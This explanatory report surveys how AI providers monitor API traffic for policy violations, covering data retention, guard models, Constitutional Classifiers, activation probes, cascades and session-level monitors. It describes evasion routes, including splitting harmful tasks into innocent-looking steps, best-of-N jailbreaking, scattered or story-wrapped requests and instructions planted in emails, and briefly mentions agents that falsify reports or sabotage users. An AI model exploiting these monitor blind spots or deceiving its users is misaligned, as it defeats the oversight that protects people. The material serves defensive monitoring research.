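# Techniques for detecting usage-policy violations in AI API traffic

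## API traffic, usage policies and abuse that takes many steps

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive its output. The customer might be one programmer or a large bank. Many customers build products on the API, so a single account can carry requests from thousands of people. Each provider has a usage policy that forbids certain uses. To enforce it, the provider runs monitors, which are automated systems that read the traffic and score or flag it for suspected violations.

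The standard monitor is a classifier, a model trained to score a single exchange (one request and the response to it) for harmful content. This works well when the harm appears in the text of one exchange, but less well for agents, which are programs in which a model carries out a task through a long series of actions. Someone misusing an agent can split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. This is called decomposition, and it causes much of the difficulty of detection.

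### What a request contains

Bolin (2026) describes the API traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Each request has three main parts. The instructions tell the model how to behave. The tools field lists the operations the model may call for, such as running a shell command or searching the web, and gives the name, description and parameters of each. The input is a list of messages. Codex starts it with a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, then adds the current folder and finally the user's message.

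The model either produces a final message for the user or outputs a tool call, such as a command that prints the contents of a file. If it outputs a tool call, Codex runs the command, adds both the call and its output to the input, and sends a new request. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to one message, so what the user thinks of as one job can reach the provider as hundreds of exchanges, which together make up a session.

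Each new request also carries everything that came before it. Codex sends the full conversation history every time instead of relying on OpenAI's servers to store it, and the old prompt forms an exact prefix of the new one. Suppose a session starts with 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and each step adds 1,000 more. The 200th request then holds 204,000 tokens, and the 200 requests together hold about 20.9 million, roughly a hundred times the amount of distinct text. A provider that runs a monitor over every request in full processes all that repeated text. Reading only the newest step takes far less compute, but the monitor loses the context of the earlier steps.

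When a session's history nears the limit of the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. A late request in a very long session may therefore no longer contain the early steps word for word.

### What stays out of the provider's sight

The model only outputs a structured request, which another program carries out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sorts tools by where that program runs. Some tools, including web search and a sandbox for executing code, run on Anthropic's servers, so the provider has a first-hand record of what happened. According to Anthropic, most tool traffic involves tools that the customer writes and runs on its own machines, sending back the result. For these tools, the provider has the tool's description, the model's call with its arguments, and whatever the customer's software reports.

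A provider may not be able to tell from API traffic whether a tool that fetches records is reading the customer's own database or somebody else's. It also doesn't learn what the customer does with the output after the session ends. It can't always tell what kind of program is calling. For example, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a request from Cowork, the company's desktop agent, looks to the server like one from any other API client.

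Still, the traffic reveals a good deal. It includes shell commands with their arguments, and the reported results contain file listings, error messages and web pages. A customer could falsify those results, but the agent would then do its job badly, so even an abuser has some reason to report them accurately.

### What usage policies forbid

Google's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers the Gemini API, lists hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content as examples of what Google's policy prohibits. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes attempted misuse ranging from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, and says Anthropic's monitors also look for offensive biology.

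Some policy violations can be identified from the text alone, but others depend almost entirely on who is acting and with whose permission. A security tester hired by a company to attack its network will scan for open ports, try known weaknesses and collect passwords. An intruder does the same things in the same order, but without the tester's contract, which the model provider never sees. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives a simpler example. A user who asks the model to click a button on a website could be testing the interface or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. A monitor can't tell which from a single click, but it might be able to from ten thousand clicks on other people's advertisements.

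Providers can settle part of the question beforehand by vetting customers, as Anthropic does for cybersecurity work through its Cyber Verification Program. Vetting doesn't necessarily reduce monitoring. Google Cloud, which resells Claude models, logs every prompt and response when a customer uses recent Claude Opus and Sonnet models under that program, but exempts other uses of the same models from this rule.

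### Four spans of evidence

Evidence of a violation can appear in one exchange or be spread over months of traffic. It helps to distinguish four spans: one exchange, one session, one account over time, and several accounts.

In the simplest case, someone asks for instructions to build a weapon and the model either supplies them or doesn't. A monitor needs only that exchange to detect a violation.

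When abuse spans a session, each step is plausible on its own, but the order of the steps reveals the purpose. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from OpenAI in which requests look like ordinary research individually but like an attempted cyberattack when viewed together. Because agents resend their history with each request, a monitor that reads the whole 150th request can see most of the session even if the provider has stored nothing. But the customer's software determines what history is sent. If it starts a new conversation for each piece of the work, the monitor receives fragments with nothing to connect them.

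Repeated requests over an account's history can be evidence of abuse. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets past the model's safeguards, though any single variation may look like clumsy phrasing. Repetition can also be evidence of a click farm.

The widest span is a campaign, meaning all the activity that serves one harmful goal. A campaign can run through many accounts, in which case even a complete record of one account shows only part of it. An account can also hold many people's traffic, so requests from two innocent users of the same product may look sinister when combined, unless the customer passes along identifiers for its end users. Anthropic also reports that some abusers use stolen credentials, which puts harmful sessions inside an honest company's account.

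A stateful monitor uses evidence kept from earlier requests to judge new ones. The two wider spans always require one. Whether a single session does depends on how much history each request carries.

### Blocking and offline detection

A provider can run a classifier while the model generates and cut the response off, or it can let the response go out and examine stored traffic afterwards, which is called offline detection. A blocking classifier has to run on every request while the customer waits, so it must be fast and use little compute, and it has little information beyond the request itself. Offline detection can use a larger, slower model and compare today's requests with last week's.

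Offline monitoring flags activity only after the response has gone out, and by then an agent that was breaking into a network may have finished. Time to detection, meaning the number of steps or hours an abuser gets before a monitor flags the activity, therefore matters. A false alarm from a blocking classifier stops an honest customer in the middle of a job, while a false alarm offline mostly wastes a reviewer's time.

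In practice, providers chain the two. Microsoft's mid-2025 documentation for the OpenAI models it serves on Azure describes classifiers that score prompts and responses, then a second layer that looks at how often and how severely a customer's traffic triggers them and whether the pattern suggests intent, as repeated jailbreak attempts do. A language model may review a sample of what those layers flag. If its verdict falls below the confidence threshold, Microsoft may bring in an employee. Passing a suspicious item to a more expensive monitor or to a person in this way is called escalation. At the end of the process, Microsoft emails the customer and, except in severe or recurring cases, typically gives them a chance to explain before suspending access.

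### How long providers keep the traffic

Offline detection can only use data the provider has kept. The retention rules as of late 2026 are in OpenAI's developer documentation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *Covered Models*, and the Google and Google Cloud pages. For Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers other companies' models, they are in the European edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

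| Service and models | What the provider keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts, responses and classifier outputs for nearly all uses | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic API, most models | Prompts and outputs | Deletion within 30 days |
| Anthropic API, Claude Fable and Mythos models | All prompts and outputs | At least 30 days |
| Google Gemini API | Prompts, added context and outputs | 55 days |
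| Google Cloud, Google's ordinary models | Prompts under investigation after a classifier flag | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and Mythos; GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| AWS Bedrock, most OpenAI models | Traffic that classifiers flag | Up to 30 days |
| AWS Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic | Up to 30 days |

Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company does not keep conversation content by default outside the Fable and Mythos models, but the same page labels 30-day retention "standard" in its settings. These statements don't fully agree, so the safest reading is that Anthropic may keep an ordinary prompt for up to 30 days.

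The middle column matters more than the right-hand one. If a provider keeps only flagged traffic, offline detection can review only what a classifier already found suspicious. When a task is split into steps and every exchange scores low, the provider has no record of it to review.

Providers make exceptions for some customers who can't accept any data storage. The usual exception is zero data retention, where the provider stores neither prompts nor responses once it has returned the response. OpenAI and Anthropic grant it case by case. OpenAI also offers Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps a customer's content out of the abuse logs but still lets other features store data. For its ordinary models, Google Cloud by default exempts customers from prompt logging if they have a Master Agreement rather than the standard online terms.

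Real-time classifiers still run on exempt customers' traffic, and providers still keep some data. Anthropic keeps the classifier results even under a zero-retention agreement and may keep a flagged session for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. It also reserves the right to withdraw the exemption for particular models and customers when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

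Under zero data retention, a provider doesn't keep the text of anything its classifiers didn't flag, so it loses most of what it would need to examine activity across many interactions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing zero-retention safety systems evaluate each interaction individually. A provider can still count an exempt account's classifier flags over time, but a task split into steps that each score low will produce few flags. Microsoft also warns that detection may be less accurate when a customer has opted out of human review.

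In 2026 the exemptions began to shrink for the most capable models. Since June 9, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for what it calls Covered Models, currently the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 onward. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites best-of-N jailbreaking, as well as espionage and extortion campaigns that classifiers can detect only by looking across many requests. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled path, for instance after a flag. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. The API returns an error if an organization without the required retention sends a request to Claude Fable 5.

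Many companies, especially in regulated industries, struggled to accept these terms, so Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced options that let customers store the data themselves. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can keep the data in its own cloud account while Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of it. The systems send flags to the customer's own staff without requiring review by an Anthropic employee. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also runs automated checks across related interactions in storage the customer controls, but OpenAI receives a signal with the category and severity of the suspected activity and can act on it. This difference matters when the customer is the abuser, because flags sent to the customer hardly help then, although they help a great deal when a thief is using the customer's credentials.

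Anthropic is still rolling out its replacement in phases, and in the meantime eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal business applications. AWS says this grace period ends on Bedrock on December 31, 2026. Some customers are therefore using these models without the stored record that Anthropic considers necessary for catching the most sophisticated misuse.

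On cloud platforms, the company that holds the traffic may not be the one that built the model. AWS's *Data retention* says that customers of the Fable models must let AWS store their content and possibly have people review it, and that AWS does not share the content with the model's developer. The documents for Google Cloud conflict. Anthropic's page says the retained data stays in Google's environment, while Google's page tells users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that they must enable sharing with Anthropic. If the data stays with the cloud company and a campaign uses both a developer's own API and a cloud platform, each company has only part of the record.

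### Measuring a monitor

Four rates describe how well a monitor does its job. Recall is the share of real violations that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, and one always has to ask what the items are: exchanges, sessions or accounts. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is in violation. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real violations, which is what a reviewer working through the flags experiences. The first three fix the fourth:

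precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When the base rate of abuse is low, most of a monitor's flags can be false even if it catches nearly all the abuse. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of one million sessions are abusive and a monitor with a recall of 94% flags 94 of them. If its false-positive rate is 10%, it also flags 99,990 of the 999,900 harmless sessions, and only about one flag in 1,065 is correct. If the false-positive rate is 0.05%, it flags about 500 harmless sessions, so roughly one flag in six is correct, and a team of people could plausibly read all the flagged sessions.

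When abuse is this rare, improving precision depends almost entirely on flagging less harmless traffic. Raising the second monitor's recall to 100% would increase its precision only from about 16% to about 17%. For half of all flags to be real, the false-positive rate would have to drop to about 0.009%, or one harmless session in 10,600.

Long sessions make that harder. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, and the provider treats a session as suspect if the classifier flags any exchange in it. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a harmless session of 200 exchanges is 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. At the session level, the good monitor in the example is very close to the bad one. The true figure would probably be lower because real errors tend to cluster. A session about network security, for example, will trigger the same classifier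 repeatedly. But comparing one monitor's false-positive rate per exchange with another's rate per session is still worthless, because the two rates measure different things.

Researchers often report a single number instead, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC is convenient because it doesn't depend on where the provider sets the threshold for a flag, but this can also make it misleading. If a monitor scores 1% of harmless sessions above every abusive one and the rest below, its AUC is 0.99. Yet it catches no abuse at any threshold that flags fewer than 1% of harmless sessions, and the provider in the example above needed a rate one-twentieth of that. For rare abuse, recall at a false-positive rate the provider can tolerate is a more useful measure.

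## Classifiers that judge one exchange at a time

### Guard models that read a written policy

Developers traditionally build a content classifier by labeling thousands of examples as safe or unsafe and training a model to reproduce the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier never receives the policy itself and has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common. It also has to be retrained whenever the provider changes the policy.

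A guard model is a language model that judges text, and some newer ones receive the written policy along with the text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download and run, takes a policy and some content (a message, a response or a whole chat), writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. A provider can change the rules by editing the policy. OpenAI uses an internal version called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. The company often launches new models with strict rules, then adjusts them as it learns what the real risks are.

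OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested models on items that each came with several policies, and counted an item as correct only if the model's verdict was right under all of them. The larger guard model got 46.3% of items right and Safety Reasoner got 52.2%. With seven policies per item, even a model that judged each one correctly 90% of the time would score only 48% if its errors were independent. The test therefore gives little idea of how many false alarms a guard model would raise in production. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a guard model that reasons from the policy.

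Guard models also use a lot of compute. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of the total. To reduce this in areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs a small, fast classifier that picks out content on the sensitive topic, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that content. The small classifier only has to recognize that a question is about biology, for example, not judge whether it is dangerous, and OpenAI sets it to miss very little.

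### Separate input and output classifiers

Anthropic instead used written rules to produce training data. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not. A language model without safety training writes requests in each category, then harmful and harmless responses to them. The researchers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They also have a model invent further attacks, and they add a pool of ordinary harmless text. Without the permitted categories, the classifier refuses too much.

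An input classifier judges the prompt. An output classifier estimates, at each token of the response, whether the complete response will be harmful, and the system stops the response if the estimate passes a threshold. Since a stopped response can't resume, training gradually shifts from scoring each token on its own to using the highest estimate so far.

About 183 active participants tried to break an early prototype, spending more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. None of the 113 attempts they reported got answers to all ten test questions about weapons with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One seemed to, but a software error had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier raised a flag. The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which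 was too much for it to be deployed.

A later version blocked over 95% of a set of artificial jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's safety training alone. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The refusal increase amounts to only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a bug bounty program found one universal jailbreak against the first-generation classifiers.

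### Exchange classifiers

Classifiers that judge the prompt and response separately can miss some attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a longer harmless text, and the model puts them back together. In the other, the model words its answer so that it looks innocent to anyone who hasn't read the prompt. Both tend to make the model less capable. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The difference suggests that attackers may find methods that reduce accuracy even less.

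An exchange classifier judges the response together with the conversation that produced it. It first scores the prompt alone, then the response in batches of tokens as the model generates it. Cunningham and colleagues didn't need new training methods, because their standard input classifier worked well when they gave it the response too.

Red-teamers (people hired or rewarded to attack a system) found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities" in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The exchange classifier's rate was less than half that of the separate classifiers, but the counts are small. If the two designs were equally strong and each query were an independent trial, luck alone would produce a split this favorable to the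 exchange classifier about one time in four. The better argument for the exchange classifier is that it closes a known gap. It also used 50% more compute, because it applied a larger model to every response.

### Linear probes

The cheapest classifiers reuse work the main model has already done. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which encode information about the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

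pₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here hₜ is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. An input of 0 gives 0.5, an input of 3 gives about 0.95 and an input of −3 gives about 0.05.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

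A raw probe gives jumpy scores, and one odd token could stop a harmless response. Cunningham and colleagues therefore train the probe on an average of the sums (before the sigmoid) over the latest 16 tokens:

sₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) ÷ 16

If one token has a sum of 20 and the fifteen before it have −4 each, the probe alone would put the probability of harm at that token close to 100%. The average over all 16 tokens is −2.5, which gives a probability of about 8%. Sixteen tokens in a row at +2 give 88%. In use, the system replaces the 16-token average with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because that requires storing only one number.

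There is a second difficulty, which is that the labels apply to whole exchanges while the probe has to score each token as it arrives. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 50% throughout the shared opening, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. The researchers instead weight the training penalty at each token by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

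weightₜ = exp(sₜ ÷ τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(sₖ ÷ τ)

The constant τ, set to 1, controls how sharply the weight concentrates on high scores. A token with an averaged score of 3 gets about 1,100 times the weight of one with −4, so the probe can rate the harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In an exchange that is harmless throughout, a confident false spike gets most of the weight, so training penalizes it heavily. This suits a blocking classifier because a single flag ends the response.

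With both changes, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% of attacks succeed across roughly 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges. This nearly matched a dedicated classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 when both were set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, but the probe flagged more harmless science questions.

It's less clear how well a probe alone holds up against someone trying to fool it. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its output. In an earlier study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, its researchers Cunningham, Peng and colleagues were more cautious. They warned that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the very model being attacked. The later red-teaming tested a probe and a separate classifier together, so it doesn't show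 how well a probe holds up alone.

### How the Constitutional Classifiers++ cascade works

A cascade runs a classifier that uses little compute on every exchange, and a more compute-intensive one only on exchanges the first one flags. The average compute per exchange is the first stage's compute plus the second stage's compute multiplied by the fraction of exchanges escalated. Because the first stage only escalates exchanges, it can raise many false alarms without refusing anyone.

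Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models, the smaller about a third as expensive as the larger. About 10% of traffic reached the larger model. The smaller one accounted for 77% of the cost because it had to read everything, so a further large saving had to come from replacing it.

The production system uses a probe there instead. Anthropic trained the classifiers on data generated from a constitution covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the paper's probe experiments, the probe learned from about a quarter of that dataset, with a larger classifier's scores as its labels. In use, the probe scores every exchange while the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

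final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These are scores before the sigmoid. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −4, the final score is −0.7, or a probability of about 33%. The researchers kept the probe's score in the final decision because the probe's mistakes tend to overlap less with the classifier's than the mistakes of two separate language-model classifiers do with each other.

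The system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring live traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the final refusal rate was 0.05%. Per million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. Some of the 500 may have been real violations, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the false-positive rate per exchange for that traffic.

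| System | Compute (first system = 100) | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.05% |

The production system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier and an eighth as much as the cascade without a probe. Anthropic estimates that applying it to Claude Opus 4 traffic would add roughly 1% to compute.

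The two abstracts for *Constitutional Classifiers++* report figures for different systems. The poster abstract for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, gives a 5.4-fold cost reduction, a 0.036% refusal rate and more than 560,000 red-team queries for the cascade of two language models. In the abstract for the conference proceedings, Cunningham and colleagues give a 40-fold cost reduction, a 0.05% refusal rate and 1,700 hours of red-teaming for the system with the probe.

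Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, based on the 0.38% figure from the 2025 paper. The researchers' own rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The table also shows slightly fewer refusals for the two middle systems than for the final one, so the probe's clear advantage is that it uses less compute.

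Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, with rewards of up to $35,000, and found one high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives. This is strong evidence, but only for one field and eight fixed questions. Bounties can also miss universal jailbreaks that determined experts find. The bounty on the cascade without a probe produced none, but expert red-teamers working outside that bounty found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

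### Long prompts

Agents resend their history with every request, so a monitor on agent traffic has to handle very long prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes do this. They trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks, using prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash that were mostly under 10,000 tokens. Then they hid attack requests in prompts that were filled with code from public repositories and were close to the model's limit of about a million tokens.

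A linear probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of these long attacks because averaging dilutes the scores of the few harmful tokens. For example, if 50 harmful tokens score +10 each and 900,000 others score −1 each, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a prompt with no attack. An attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight more heavily, still missed 88%.

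Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt solves the dilution problem but causes more false alarms on long prompts, because they offer more chances for a harmless passage to score high. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had proposed taking the peak of a running average, which caught 98% of the long attacks in the Gemini tests but also flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A version that took the single highest token score from each of 20 learned scorers caught all the long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

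Kramár and colleagues selected a design for further tests that computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts, although it had never trained on a long prompt. Training an ordinary attention probe directly on long prompts reduced misses to 1.3%, with a similar rate of false alarms, but required 22 times the training resources.

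These are large improvements, and the research informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. But the probe still flags 1.2% of ordinary long prompts, about 24 times the 0.05% that Anthropic reported for its own traffic. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two systems cover different subjects and kinds of text. Even so, a probe that flags this many ordinary prompts would need a second stage.

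Kramár and colleagues tested such a cascade, which uses the probe's verdict when the score is very low or very high and sends all other cases to a language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues also report that such a cascade can outperform Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

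The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the classifier, missed 21%. Security is hard for any such classifier to judge because attack requests closely resemble defensive ones. The probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of short, harmless security questions, and Flash wrongly flagged 14%.

### False alarms over a session

If errors are independent, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.05% per exchange will wrongly flag at least one exchange in about 9.5% of harmless 200-exchange sessions. The share is 2.5% for sessions of 50 exchanges and 39% for sessions of 1,000. Reducing it to one in 2,000 for 200-exchange sessions would require a false-positive rate of about one in 400,000 per exchange.

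Errors are rarely independent, though. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how widely the share of harmless sessions with a false flag can vary for a given rate per exchange, p. In sessions of n exchanges, the share can be anywhere from p, when every exchange in an affected session is flagged, to n × p, when no session has more than one false flag. With p at 0.05% and 200 exchanges per session, that range is 0.05% to 10%. A provider therefore has to measure the session rate on whole sessions.

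False positives are likely to cluster within sessions in agent traffic. If a classifier reads the whole conversation, a harmless passage that triggers it at step 20 will still be in the prompt at step 21 and can trigger it again. A session's topic may also cause repeated errors. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that probes that look for malicious instructions in what an agent reads also respond to the conversation itself. If a misuse probe does the same, its mistakes will fall repeatedly on the same sessions.

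Suppose that 1% of harmless sessions involve security work, that the classifier wrongly flags 5% of exchanges in them, and that it never errs elsewhere. The average false-flag rate is still 0.05% per exchange. Over 200 exchanges, practically every security session gets at least one false flag and no other session gets any, so about 1% of harmless sessions are flagged, instead of the 9.5% expected if errors were spread evenly. The provider's reviewers have far fewer false flags toWork through, but security professionals are much worse off and may need some form of verified access to work at all.

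Clustering also makes it less effective to wait for a second flag before acting. If errors were independent, waiting would cut the share of harmless 200-step sessions affected from 9.5% to about 0.5%. But the security sessions in the example average ten false flags each, so requiring a second flag would spare almost none of them.

Results on agents suggest that low false-alarm rates are hard to reach. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 57% of the bad sessions when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of harmless turns, but only 19% when the threshold allowed 1%. The probe targets deception by the agent itself, but a monitor for customer misuse also needs a low false-alarm rate. Gao tested probes that predict whether an agent will obey planted instructions. Thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate gave rates of 19%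 to 20% on new tasks.

Showing that a monitor meets a strict limit takes a lot of data. According to Gao, setting a threshold with 95% confidence requires at least log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − limit) independent harmless cases. The formula gives 59 cases for a 5% limit and about 6,000 complete harmless sessions for a limit of 0.05% per session. Those sessions also have to resemble the traffic the monitor will later be used on.

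### Tasks made of permissible steps

An exchange classifier can be enough for some long tasks because they can't be completed without an exchange that is forbidden in itself. Sharma and colleagues modeled making a weapon as a series of steps, giving an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each. The chance of getting detailed answers to all of ten steps is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model assumes that steps are independent and equally difficult. Persistent attackers will also try again, but this exposes them to more checks. If an agent makes ten overtly harmful requests, a classifier with only a 30% chance of catching each has a 97% chance of catching at least one, provided its misses are independent.

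Some misuse consists entirely of steps that are permissible on their own. A hired security tester and an intruder can send nearly the same requests, so a low score on each exchange is correct. Lowering the threshold would flag the tester along with the intruder. Labeling the intruder's steps as harmful and retraining wouldn't help either, because the classifier would be trained on nearly identical text with opposite labels.

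Reading the whole conversation helps somewhat, if the customer's software sends it. Kramár and colleagues included attacks that begin innocently and become explicitly malicious over several turns. Their selected probe missed 26% of these and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. A harmful task split into innocent-looking pieces is even harder to detect, since it may never become explicit. The red-teaming results don't establish how well an exchange classifier would detect such tasks. Some of Sharma and colleagues' participants tried splitting tasks this way, but they were asking a chatbot a fixed set of questions about weapons, many of which eventually call for forbidden content.

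A low score may still contain a little evidence of abuse. Suppose a faint hint, such as a reference to a machine outside the customer's network, appears in 10% of exchanges in honest sessions and 20% in abusive ones. If one session in 10,000 is abusive, seeing the hint in a single exchange raises the probability of abuse to about one in 5,000, which is far too low to act on. Over 200 exchanges, however, an honest session would average 20 hints and an abusive one 40. If the hints were independent, fewer than one honest session in 50,000 would reach 40. Real hints would cluster as false alarms do, so the separation would be weaker. But a classifier that judges each exchange and then discards the score can't use the difference.

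## Monitors that follow an agent session step by step

Faint hints of misuse spread over many exchanges can be detected only by reading those exchanges together. One way is to have a second language model read the agent's session as it grows and give a new suspicion score after each step. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 such monitors on about 6,200 transcripts. Most could distinguish a harmless task from a harmful one split into innocent-looking requests, but they were bad at identifying when the harm began. Many also failed almost completely when the harmful instruction came from an email or web page instead of the user.

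### What the monitor reads, when it scores and what it judges

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by three choices: its view (which part of the session it reads), its cadence (which messages it scores) and its scoring function (what it judges and how). Fourteen of their 17 monitors are general language models prompted to give a rating. The researchers put this rating on a scale from 1 to 10 and usually average it over five answers. The other three monitors use guard models. A monitor flags a session at the first message whose score reaches a chosen threshold.

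Four designs cover the main options:

- A single-message monitor reads only the agent's current message and rates the action in it.
- A full-history content monitor reads everything so far, scores after every message from anyone, and rates how malicious the tasks look when taken together.
- A full-history action monitor reads the same text but scores only the agent's messages, and it rates what the agent is doing now.
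- An extract-and-evaluate monitor makes two model calls for each of the agent's messages. The first reads the history and copies out at least five passages that bear on whether the agent is up to something. The second reads only those passages and the user's first message, and gives the score.

The last design comes from research on catching AI agents that sabotage their own users, where monitors often did better with less to read.

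Monitors that reread the full history at every step are expensive to run, as are monitors that read every API request in full. Scoring only the agent's messages reduces the amount of text to read. Extract-and-evaluate has the same problem because its first call still reads the full history.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning adds to the cost and may not help. It multiplied the output of Qwen3.6 27B, an open-weight model, by 38 to 113 and slightly lowered its AUC with every prompt tested. With Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, it multiplied output by 49 to 80 and raised AUC by 0.013 to 0.036. Using a small model looks like a better way to save money, at least for decomposition, where both full-history designs kept an AUC of at least 0.90 with a 2-billion-parameter model.

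### How the researchers made the transcripts

The decomposition half of the benchmark builds on DecomposedHarm, a dataset from *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* by Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues (June 2025). They took harmful agent tasks, rewrote each as a list of requests that look harmless separately, and had people check the results. They also proposed a sequential monitor. After each request, it reads all the user's requests so far, estimates the probability of harmful intent, and stops the session if the estimate passes a threshold. A small model with a good prompt did this better than reasoning models and cost much less.

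DecomposedHarm contains only the user's side of the conversation, and its scoring gives full credit for a flag on the first request. Pramod and colleagues turned its 582 harmful and 583 harmless request lists into full agent sessions, using Gemma to write the agent's messages and tool calls and to make up the tool results. Another 582 sessions mix harmless requests in among the harmful ones. The added requests lowered recall by only one to five percentage points with Gemma as the monitor.

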